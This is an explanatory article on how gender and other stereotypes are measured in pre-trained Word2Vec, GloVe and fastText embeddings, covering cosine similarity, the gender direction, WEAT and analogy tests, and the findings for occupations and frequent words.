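# Stereotypes in pre-trained word embeddings: Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText

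## What are Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText, and which ready-made vectors are in use?

Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText are three methods for representing words as lists of numbers, so that a computer can compare them. Google researchers released Word2Vec in 2013, Stanford University released GloVe in 2014, and Facebook's AI laboratory released fastText in 2016. Each method derives the numbers from a large body of text. The makers also published ready-made lists that other people build into their software. Researchers have since found gender, racial, religious and age stereotypes in those lists. For instance, the numbers for some occupations are closer to the numbers for "he" than to those for "she".

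### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Many earlier language programs stored each word as a position in a vocabulary list. The first Word2Vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), pointed out that this method does not capture similarity between words. If "tea" is number 512 and "coffee" is number 9,040, the numbers don't show that the words are related. A word vector, or word embedding, replaces the single number with an ordered list of numbers, often 300 long. A training program sets these numbers so that related words have similar lists.

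The program learns from a body of text called the corpus. It uses co-occurrence, the appearance of two words within a few words of each other, and has no dictionary. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counted co-occurrences in six billion words of text and found "solid" 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about twelve times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". The counts therefore reflect physical differences between ice and steam, although nobody entered that information. "Water" often appears near both words and "fashion" rarely appears near either, so they do little to distinguish ice from steam.

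According to *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), all the methods of this family rely on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that the contexts in which a word appears capture its meaning. "Tea" and "coffee", for example, both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink". Because their neighbours are largely the same, a program that has to predict a word's neighbours from its vector does best when it gives the two words similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same sentence.

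Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. Suppose that a vector had only two numbers, the first for how often a word appears near "drink" and the second for how often it appears near "road". Let "tea" be (8, 2), "coffee" (9, 1) and "lorry" (1, 9). On graph paper each pair of numbers makes an arrow from the origin. The arrows for tea and coffee are about 8 degrees apart, and those for tea and lorry about 70 degrees. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle. To calculate it, multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

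- tea and coffee: (8 × 9 + 2 × 1) / (√68 × √82) ≈ 0.99
- tea and lorry: (8 × 1 + 2 × 9) / (√68 × √82) ≈ 0.35

Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0 and opposite arrows score −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so "cocoa" at (4, 1), with each count half of tea's, scores exactly 1 with tea.

The individual numbers in real vectors don't have clear labels such as "near drink", but the calculation is the same with 300 numbers as with two. Google's *word2vec* project page lists "spain" (0.68), "belgium" (0.67) and "netherlands" (0.65) as the nearest neighbours of "france" in one set of vectors. For "frog", the Stanford NLP Group, which maintains GloVe, lists "frogs", "toad" and "lizard", along with little-known scientific names for groups of frogs, such as "litoria" and "eleutherodactylus".

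Words used in similar ways do not always have similar meanings. Opposites often have a high cosine similarity because they appear in the same kinds of sentence. When Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) compared one new set of vectors with human similarity ratings in *A New Pair of GloVes*, the ten worst mismatches were all pairs of opposites with a high cosine, such as "agree" and "argue". Similarly, a high cosine between a word for a group of people and an unflattering adjective means that the corpus uses the two words in similar contexts, but it does not show what the sentences asserted about the group.

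Differences between vectors also carry information. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) subtracted the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid", added the vector for "France", and got a result closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Similarly, the difference between "man" and "woman" should roughly match the differences between "king" and "queen" and between "brother" and "sister". Where they do match, a single direction in the space corresponds to gender, and researchers can check where any other word falls along it.

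### How the three methods work

Word2Vec has two versions: skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from a given word, and continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts a word from those around it. During training, the program adjusts the word vectors so that real neighbours score higher and randomly drawn words score lower.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, first goes through the whole corpus once and counts how often each pair of words occurs together, usually within ten words on either side. Pairs that are farther apart get less weight. It then fits vectors that reproduce those counts as closely as possible.

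fastText extends Word2Vec with pieces of words. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, gave a vector to every run of three to six characters and represented a word as the sum of its pieces, plus one vector for the word as a whole. A word that never occurred in the corpus can therefore still get a vector, and the German "Tischtennis" (table tennis) shares part of its numbers with "Tennis".

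fastText marks the beginning and end of each word, so it keeps the letters "her" inside "where" separate from the feminine pronoun "her".

The methods differ in procedure but draw on the same kind of data. Pennington and colleagues argued that counting and predicting are not dramatically different at a fundamental level, because both depend on the co-occurrence statistics of the corpus.

### The program and the published file

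"Word2Vec" can mean a training program or a file of vectors that Google made with it. The program can be trained on any corpus, and training it on Wikipedia produces different vectors than training it on tweets. Findings of bias therefore apply to particular files. "GloVe is sexist" is too vague to test, but anyone with the 840-billion-token GloVe file can test a claim about its vectors for "nurse" and "she".

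A few files matter so much because most people download word vectors instead of training their own, so the associations in a popular file pass into many projects. In *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, the paper behind the English fastText files, Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017) observed that training on web-scale text is cumbersome and that many practitioners prefer to download vectors. They added that the large ready-made GloVe files had proved useful to researchers without the time to train their own, even though an earlier comparison had found the original Word2Vec faster to train and more accurate.

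The table lists the main public files. Its figures come from Google's project page, the Stanford group's download list, and fastText's pages *English word vectors* and *Word vectors for 157 languages*, with some details from the papers that accompany the files. A token is one occurrence of a word or punctuation mark.

| File | Corpus | Tokens | Vocabulary | Year of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
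| Word2Vec Google News | Part of Google News | about 100 billion | 3 million words and phrases | 2013 |
| GloVe 6B | Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword 5 (newswire) | 6 billion | 400,000 | 2014 |
| GloVe 42B | Common Crawl (web pages) | 42 billion | 1.9 million | 2014 |
| GloVe 840B | Common Crawl, capital letters kept | 840 billion | 2.2 million | 2014 |
| GloVe Twitter | 2 billion tweets | 27 billion | 1.2 million | 2014 |
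| GloVe 2024 Wikipedia and Gigaword | Wikipedia 2024 and Gigaword 5 | 11.9 billion | 1.29 million | 2025 |
| GloVe 2024 Dolma | Part of Dolma (web pages, Reddit, books) | 220 billion | 1.2 million | 2025 |
| fastText wiki-news | Wikipedia 2017, UMBC web text, statmt.org news | 16 billion | 1 million | 2017 |
| fastText crawl | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 2 million | 2017 |
| fastText 157 languages | Common Crawl and Wikipedia, one model per language | varies: 66 billion from the web for German, 1.9 billion for Hindi | varies | 2018 |

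The Google News file includes phrases because Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues merged words that often appear together and seldom apart. The "Boston Globe", for example, is a newspaper, a meaning that can't be derived by combining those of "Boston" and "globe". The researchers' paper suggests the file was trained with skip-gram, but Cultural Cartography, a project that offers the file to users of the statistics language R, quotes a training command from Mikolov that uses CBOW with a window of five words. Mikolov put the training time at about nine hours on one machine.

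Capitalization matters for any study that uses people's names, because in a lowercase file the first name "Rose" and the flower share one vector. Pennington and colleagues lowercased the text for their 6- and 42-billion-token files but not for the 840-billion-token file.

The Stanford group released the 2024 GloVe files in July 2025; the label refers to the date of the text. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so Carlson and colleagues included two copies of Gigaword in the corpus to restore the balance between the two sources. They also recorded their data and settings in detail, since nobody had carefully documented the exact data versions behind the 2014 files. The new Wikipedia and Gigaword file has vectors for words such as "covid", "nonbinary", "latinx" and "transwoman", which its 2014 counterpart lacks. A study of the older file therefore cannot measure how it represents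 the groups named by the last three words.

For each of the two English corpora, fastText offers one set of vectors trained with word pieces and one without, so not all fastText vectors use the feature that distinguishes the method. In the multilingual collection, quality varies widely between languages. Grave and colleagues tested their vectors on analogy questions, such as those pairing Paris with France, and got 72.9 per cent right in German and 32.1 per cent in Hindi. An older collection, fastText's *Wiki word vectors*, covers 294 languages and was trained only on Wikipedia text.

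### Static embeddings and contextual models

All the files in the table hold static embeddings, in which each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. "Bank" has the same 300 numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan", a blend of both uses weighted towards the more common one. A contextual model, such as Google's BERT of 2018, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the text around it, so "bank" gets a different vector in each phrase. The large language models behind today's chatbots also work this way, and they need far more computing than looking up a vector in a file. Static embeddings are convenient for studying stereotypes because the association between two words is a single fixed number, which researchers can calculate without choosing a test sentence.

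### Who still uses the files

Static vectors are no longer the leading edge of language technology, but Carlson and colleagues named three uses they still have: when data is scarce, when computing power is limited, and when people want to see why a system behaves as it does. They tested their new vectors in Stanza, Stanford's language-processing toolkit, by having it find and label names in news text. With 50-number vectors and articles from outside the United States, the score rose from 82.1 with the 2014 file to 84.6 with the 2024 file. On the classic 2003 test, the scores hardly changed. In one example sentence, the tagger labelled "Bolsonaro" as a place with the older vectors and as a person with the newer ones.

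Other people repackage the files for convenience. NeuML's *FastText StaticVectors model* is a copy of an English fastText file that runs in Python with only the NumPy library. In mid-2026, its page showed 1,255 downloads in a month. Gensim's *Releases* include a fastText file that programmers can load with one line of code, so they can use the vectors without visiting the page that describes the corpus.

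Meta, Facebook's parent company, archived fastText's code repository in March 2024. The code remains available, but its makers no longer develop it there. Around August 2025, the *fasttext* page on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, still showed about 4.8 million downloads in a month from Python's package index. These downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the ready-made English vectors, because fastText also sorts texts into categories and identifies languages, and people who install it for those jobs may never use the vectors.

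Teachers use these methods because they are small enough to explain in full. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces fastText by splitting "where" into pieces, an example taken from the original paper.

Software builders treat stereotypes in the vectors as a fault, but social scientists may want to measure them as evidence of how a society writes. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) used 44,813 ratings of how hateful online comments about people of colour were. They represented each comment as a weighted average of GloVe vectors and tested whether white raters and raters of colour responded to different kinds of wording. The two groups largely agreed. The small difference between them explained about 1.9 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern and the raters' race.

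The authors then repeated the analysis with the 840-billion-token GloVe file. The statistical difference between the groups remained, but the words that seemed to explain it changed considerably. They advise readers to treat such word lists as exploratory descriptions of one model's geometry, not as stable facts about the raters.

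## How can a stereotype be measured in a set of numbers?

None of the 300 numbers in a word vector stands for "female" or "pleasant", so researchers measure a stereotype by comparing words with one another. "Nurse" is close to "woman", but that shows little by itself, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man". All three words refer to people. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, treated a difference between the two similarities as a sign of bias, but only for words like "nurse" that have no gender by definition. "Brother" should be closer to "man" than to "woman" because a brother is male by definition.

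Most findings about stereotypes in word vectors come from one of three methods: projection onto a gender direction, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), and analogies.

### The gender direction

The simplest measure starts by subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", which gives a vector pointing from "he" to "she". The cosine between this vector and the vector for an occupation is positive if the occupation is more closely associated with "she" and negative if it is more closely associated with "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the two pronouns because they are frequent and have few other meanings. "Man" is less suitable because it is also an exclamation ("oh man!") and a verb ("man the station").

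Because any single pair of gendered words has its quirks, "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" combined ten: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. The ten vector differences would be parallel if gender worked identically in every pair, but the pairs carry different stereotypes, some words have extra meanings, and any finite corpus adds noise.

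To find what the pairs have in common, the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the line along which a set of points varies most:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. For each pair, find the midpoint of the two vectors and subtract it from both. Whatever the two words share, such as parenthood in "mother" and "father", drops out.
3. Find the direction that accounts for the largest share of the variation that remains. This first principal component is the gender direction, g.

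In the Google News file, the first component explained most of the variation in the ten differences, far more than any other component. With ten random vectors, the share explained declined gradually from one component to the next. The researchers also checked the pairs against human judgement. Crowd workers in the United States listed words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as "sewing". Sorting the words by whether they were closer to "she" or to "he" classified 92 per cent of the first list and 89 per cent of the second correctly. The Mary–John pair was the least accurate on the definitional words, at 75 per cent.

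Zero on this scale is not quite neutral. Both "female" and "male" fell on the female side, with "female" further from zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the cause. A score slightly to one side of zero therefore means little by itself, and comparing words with each other is safer.

To summarise a whole list of words that ought to be neutral, N, they defined a score called DirectBias:

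DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over every word w in N

Here |N| is the number of words, and c sets how strict the measure is. Suppose three occupations have cosines of 0.20, −0.10 and 0.03 with the gender direction. With c = 1, DirectBias is the average of their absolute values, 0.11. With c = 0, every word with a nonzero cosine counts as 1, so the score is 1. That setting suits a case such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. The formula ignores the sign of each cosine, so a file in which every occupation leaned female could score the same as one in which half leaned female and half male.

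For 327 occupation words in the Google News file, DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction, but the average component seems modest. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, and two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. This comparison is rough because word vectors don't spread evenly in all directions. Some of the occupation words could still be strongly gendered.

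Gender can also affect the similarity between two words that are both supposed to be neutral. In the Google News file "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", possibly because all three words have gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this indirect bias. To measure it, they removed the gender component from both vectors, scaled what was left back to length 1, and calculated how much of the original similarity had disappeared:

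β(w, v) = [cos(w, v) − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / cos(w, v)

The symbol ⊥ marks a vector without its gender component. If two words have a cosine of 0.20 and each has a component of 0.30 along the gender direction, gender contributes 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. That leaves 0.11, or 0.12 after rescaling, so β is (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.20, about 40 per cent. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67 per cent. For "pitcher" and "softball", it was −1 per cent, which is the desired result because softball teams have pitchers.

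### The Word Embedding Association Test

Finding a direction of this kind requires matched pairs of words, and many groups of words don't have them. For example, no insect corresponds to "tulip" in the way that "he" corresponds to "she". The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs only lists of words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998.

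In the psychological test, people sort words as quickly as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairing. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists use the difference in reaction time as a measure of how strongly people associate the two ideas. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

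The test takes two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y (flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word first receives a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the word is closer, on average, to the pleasant words. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and takes the difference:

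S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over all x in X − Σ s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The effect size, d, compares the averages of the two sets and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the individual scores:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Lastly, a permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the result. It pools the target words, divides them into two new sets of equal size, Xᵢ and Yᵢ, and recalculates the statistic. The p-value is the probability that a random division gives a larger value than the real one:

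p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

One sentence in the paper describes shuffling the attribute words, but the formula shuffles the target words. R-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), the manual for a software package that reruns the tests, confirms that the attribute words stay fixed.

For a single word, such as an occupation name, Caliskan and colleagues divided s by the spread of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. They named this variant the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT) because they used it to compare vectors with facts such as the percentage of women in an occupation.

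Before turning to race and gender, they tried WEAT on two associations that nearly everyone shares and nobody worries about. The first test compared 25 flowers and 25 insects with 25 pleasant words ("caress", "rainbow", "holiday" in its American form "vacation") and 25 unpleasant ones ("filth", "vomit", "prison"). The second replaced the flowers and insects with 25 musical instruments and 25 weapons. They ran both on the 840-billion-token GloVe file and repeated them on the Google News file:

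| Test | People (32 participants) | GloVe 840B | Word2Vec Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | d = 1.35 | d = 1.50 | d = 1.54 |
| Instruments and weapons | d = 1.66 | d = 1.53 | d = 1.63 |

The p-values for the vectors were all below one in a million. Two methods trained on different text gave nearly the same result, and it was the one the researchers had expected. This is good evidence that WEAT can detect a real association. The close match with the human figures is less meaningful, because d describes reaction times in the psychological test, whereas the "subjects" in WEAT are words. Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing the numbers directly, since the vectors pool the writing of many people and contain no information about how those people differ.

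The word lists came from the psychological studies, so the researchers could not pick words that happened to give a strong result. Long lists also reduce the effect of double meanings. For example, "cricket" is a sport as well as an insect, but it is only one of the 25 words in its list.

### A worked case with four words

Suppose each target set contains two words. The words in X have scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and those in Y have scores of −0.04 and −0.08. The means are 0.08 and −0.06, so the gap between the sets is 0.14. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.073, so d = 0.14 / 0.073 ≈ 1.92.

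That is close to the maximum of 2. The standard deviation reflects both the distance between the sets and the variation within them. Here half the gap is 0.07 and each score lies 0.02 from the mean of its own set, so the standard deviation is √(0.07² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.073. If the words within each set had identical scores, the standard deviation would be half the gap and d would be exactly 2.

If every score is divided by ten, the gap shrinks to 0.014 and the standard deviation to 0.0073, but d is still 1.92. This is because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how large the association is. In R-universe's *Replication Replication*, a rerun on the GloVe file, two tests both have a d of 1.50, although the average gap in one is half as large as in the other. For flowers and insects, the test statistic S is 2.24 with 25 words in each set, which gives an average gap of 0.090. For European-American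 and African-American first names, S is 0.73 with 16 names in each set, which gives an average gap of 0.045. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that with only one word in each set, d is always 2 or −2, however slight the similarities.

Adding 0.20 to all four scores would also leave d unchanged, but it would make every word closer to the pleasant list than to the unpleasant one. A high d for two groups of names therefore means that one group leans further towards the pleasant words than the other, not that either group is close to the unpleasant words.

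These properties matter when researchers describe a result as "large". By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large (*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, 2026). Almost every result above is very large on that scale, but this means only that the word sets are cleanly separated. A low d proves little, because WEAT can confirm that a model contains a particular stereotype but, according to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), cannot prove that the stereotype is absent. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* also lists later versions of the test for sentences, contextual models and speech.

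The permutation test has limits of its own when the lists are short. Four words can form two equal sets in only six ways:

| Words in the first set | S |
|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.06 (the real division) | 0.28 |
| 0.10 and −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 and −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.06 and −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.06 and −0.08 | −0.08 |
| −0.04 and −0.08 | −0.28 |

No division scores higher than the real one, so the formula gives p = 0, which is absurd for a test on four words. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, also count divisions that score the same as the real one. That includes the real division itself, so p becomes 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p that four words can give, so such a test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Two sets of eight words, the size in several of the gender tests, allow 12,870 divisions, and two sets of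 25 allow about 126 trillion.

The 126 trillion divisions are too many to check one by one. May and colleagues report that the original program instead drew 100,000 at random, fitted a normal (bell-shaped) curve to the results, and read the p-value off the curve. This is how a test with 100,000 draws could produce a p-value below one in ten million. Such tiny values depend on the curve's shape far out in its tail, so they aren't reliable as literal probabilities. The original program also divided by one less than the number of words when calculating the standard deviation. This lowers d from 1.92 to 1.67 in the four-word case, but by only about 1 per cent with 50 words.

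### Analogies

The best-known evidence of bias in word vectors is an analogy: "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The program that answers such questions, the solver, uses the same arithmetic that gets from "Madrid" to "Paris", here "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman". With vectors of length 1, the word nearest to the result is the x with the highest value of

cos(x, computer programmer) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

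In the Google News file the solver returns "homemaker", and Bolukbasi and colleagues put the analogy in the title of their paper. It is easy to read this as the file's considered opinion of what a female programmer is. However, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software may not return any word that was in the question. "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is an impossible answer, whatever the vectors contain. They removed the rule and asked the same questions of the Google News file:

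| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The last column doesn't show that the file is unbiased either. A word from the question tends to score high because its cosine with itself is 1. Suppose that "computer programmer" has a cosine of 0.25 with "man" and 0.15 with "woman". It is closer to "man", but its score is still 1 − 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90, and another word is unlikely to score as high. The same happens with harmless analogies. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule for questions about such things as plurals, capitals and verb forms, and the solver returned one of the words in the question 98 per cent of the time. Without the rule,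 Nissim and colleagues even got "man is to king as woman is to king", and accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 74 to 21 per cent.

The rule is therefore reasonable for questions whose correct answer is a different word, such as "queen". "Man is to doctor as woman is to" has no such answer, and the intended relation is unclear. Several of the top ten answers, including "gynecologist" and "obstetrician", are professions whose patients are women. When Nissim and colleagues asked "man is to doctor as dog is to", they got "veterinarian", an answer clearly based on who the patient is.

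Researchers can also find what they are looking for by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to report. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally entered a question about race the wrong way round. They still found an answer in the list that seemed to support the stereotype, so the analogy they reported was the reverse of the one they had obtained. They corrected the mistake, but a later version included the answer "warzone" to a question about Muslims. When Nissim and colleagues reran that question with the standard solver, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average.

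Bolukbasi and colleagues had recognised some of these problems. An appendix to their paper states that the usual solver excludes the input word because it would often be the closest match. For their main analysis of analogies they wrote a different program, which starts from only two words, "she" and "he", and generates both halves of the other pair. It scores every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

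score = cos(she − he, x − y) if the distance between x and y is at most 1, and 0 otherwise

A pair of words scores highly if the difference between their vectors is parallel to the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The distance limit, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, excludes pairs of largely unrelated words. The researcher has less influence on the outcome because they don't have to choose which words to test, such as "doctor". Crowd workers then judged the top 150 pairs, which included many harmless ones such as queen–king, and a majority of the workers rated 29 pairs as stereotypes.

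The generator is fairer than the solver, but the objection still partly applies. A word paired with itself has a difference of zero and scores 0, so the generator cannot produce doctor–doctor either. Its results also depend on the settings. Nissim and colleagues adapted its formula to the question about the doctor. With the original distance limit and the 50,000 most frequent words, the answer was "midwife". With 10,000 words it was "nurse", and with 100,000 it was "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th and so had just missed the original cutoff. With the original vocabulary and a slightly tighter distance limit of 0.8, it was "doctors". "Computer programmer" ranks 57,255th, so the generator could not have produced the analogy in the paper's title, which came from the ordinary solver.

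*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) proposes dropping the solver and directly measuring whether the differences between the vectors of related words are parallel, and whether they are more parallel than the differences between those of words paired at random.

The homemaker analogy is poor evidence, but Nissim and colleagues still wrote that embeddings encode human biases and that analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them. Their objection does not affect the gender direction or WEAT, because neither involves searching for a best answer. Checking whether "computer programmer" is closer to "he" or to "she" only requires comparing two cosines, which do not depend on any rule about permitted answers.

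## Which gender stereotypes have been found?

The best-documented gender stereotypes in the public embedding files concern work. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" are closer to "she" than to "he", while "architect" and "boss" are closer to "he". Researchers have also found that words for women are more closely associated with words about family, the arts, appearance and pornography, and words for men with words about careers, science, sport and war. Most of the evidence comes from Google News Word2Vec, the 840-billion-token GloVe file and the fastText file trained on Common Crawl.

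### Occupations in the Google News file

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupation words in the Google News file along the line from "he" to "she". They left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling already indicates a gender. The twelve most extreme words at each end were:

- towards "she": homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer, guidance counselor
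- towards "he": maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot, boss

Ten crowd workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgements had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions in the file, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. "Nurse" and "boss" reflect familiar stereotypes, but the stereotype behind "protege" is less clear. News reports may have used that word mostly about men.

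Crowd workers rated 29 of the 150 she–he analogies as stereotypes. These included work-related pairs such as nurse–surgeon and cosmetics–pharmaceuticals, as well as sewing–carpentry, giggle–chuckle and cupcakes–pizzas. The workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate, such as convent–monastery and ovarian cancer–prostate cancer.

The pattern does not depend on one corpus or one training method. Bolukbasi and colleagues found it in vectors trained on news text, which they had thought might contain little bias because many of its authors are professional journalists. When they placed the same occupations on the he–she line in a GloVe file trained on web pages, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. Caliskan and colleagues (2017) used a different measure and got 0.86 for the same kind of comparison. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) also found consistent gender stereotypes in vectors they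 trained on more than 65 million words from conversations, books, films and television for children and adults.

### Indirect bias

The link between "receptionist" and "softball" is not the only case of indirect bias in the Google News file. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew a line from "softball" to "football", looked for the occupations at each end, and calculated gender's share of each similarity:

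| Occupation | Closer to | Share of the similarity due to gender |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | softball | −1% |
| bookkeeper | softball | 20% |
| registered nurse | softball | 29% |
| waitress | softball | 35% |
| homemaker | softball | 38% |
| receptionist | softball | 67% |
| footballer | football | 2% |
| businessman | football | 31% |
| maestro | football | 42% |

Deleting "he", "she" and every other gendered word from the file would not change these similarities. A program that matches CVs to vacancies could therefore put an applicant who plays softball closer to "receptionist" without using any gendered words.

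The percentages are estimates, and gender often explains only part of the similarity between two words. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be similar anyway because mathematicians study geometry. When the researchers removed the gender component from the vectors, "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end. "Bookkeeper" remained in fourth place, so something other than the measured gender direction must connect it with softball.

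### Careers, mathematics and science

Caliskan and colleagues used WEAT to look for three gender stereotypes that psychologists had already measured in people. The first test compared eight male names, such as John and Kevin, and eight female names, such as Amy and Donna, with words for careers ("salary", "office") and families ("wedding", "cousins"). The other two compared school subjects with male terms ("he", "son") and female terms ("she", "daughter"). The table gives the effect sizes (d):

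| Stereotype | People | GloVe 840B | Word2Vec Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.72 (about 39,000 participants) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.82 (about 28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The career result is the strongest, with a p-value of at most 0.001 in GloVe and 0.0001 in Word2Vec. For mathematics, the values were 0.018 and 0.027. Either would be modest evidence on its own, especially since the researchers ran ten tests on each file, but the evidence is stronger because both files gave the same result.

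The mathematics and science tests are not independent, however, because they share seven of their eight arts words and most of their male and female terms. An unusual vector for "poetry" or "dance" would affect both results. The science list also contains "Einstein", a man's surname, which could add to the male association for reasons unrelated to science itself.

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeats the tests with much longer lists of attribute words from a standard psychological dictionary, so the results depend less on a few words. It reports no clear difference between male and female names in how positive or negative their associations are. Gender stereotypes in word vectors mostly link women and men with different activities and roles, and a general dislike of either group is much harder to find.

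### Occupations and the share of women who do them

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the GloVe embeddings with employment statistics. For 50 occupations in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2015, they measured how much closer each occupation word was to eight female terms than to eight male ones. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in the occupation.

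This is much higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, but their figure compares the vectors with crowd judgements of what is a stereotype, while this one compares them with who does the job. The word lists also differ. The 50 occupations were common ones such as "plumber", "librarian" and "electrician", whereas the longer list in the earlier study included "warrior" and "socialite".

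The match with employment is also a little rough because the file has no vectors for phrases. The researchers replaced "chemical engineer" with "engineer", for instance, and dropped occupations that they couldn't reduce to a single word.

They ran a similar test on 50 first names that both women and men use, such as Kelly, Jordan and Terry. A name's female association in the vectors correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with that name in the 1990 US census. The vectors therefore also contain gender information that hardly anyone would call a stereotype.

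### The most frequent words

These tests all began with a stereotype that the researchers already had in mind. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, went through the vocabulary instead. They scored each word by whether it was closer to eight words for women or eight words for men, in both the 840-billion-token GloVe file and the fastText crawl file. The table shows how many words were closer to men:

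| Most frequent words | GloVe 840B | fastText crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 774 | 651 |
| 10,000 | 6,497 | 5,764 |
| 100,000 | 54,967 | 56,603 |

Many of these words lean only slightly. Of the 774 in GloVe, 578 had an effect size above 0.2, but only 49 had one above 0.8. Among the words that leaned female, 17 had an effect size above 0.8.

The researchers took the results as evidence of a "masculine default" in online English, but the figure of 77 per cent may partly reflect how common the words are, not only what people write about men. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that scores in pre-trained GloVe vectors shift steadily from male to female as words become rarer. The roughly 3,000 most frequent words tend to lean male, and less frequent words lean female on average.

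### Topics and parts of speech

For GloVe, the 2022 survey also sorted words into topics. The researchers took the 1,000 most frequent words with at least a medium-sized female association, and did the same for male associations. A program divided each set into eleven clusters of similar words, which the researchers then named.

The female clusters included beauty, fashion, cooking, and health and relationships. The male ones included engineering, large technology companies, sport, religion, and war and violence. "CEO" and "Chairman" were in the same cluster as male first names.

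Two of the eleven female clusters consisted of pornographic terms and sexual insults, and no male cluster did. These two clusters also contained ordinary words such as "girl", "Mom" and "teens", and the word "Asian". Their number is less informative than their content, because the file keeps capital letters and the program grouped capitalised and lowercase words separately. "Girl" is one of the eight words that represent women in the test, so its frequent use on pornographic pages may explain some of the association.

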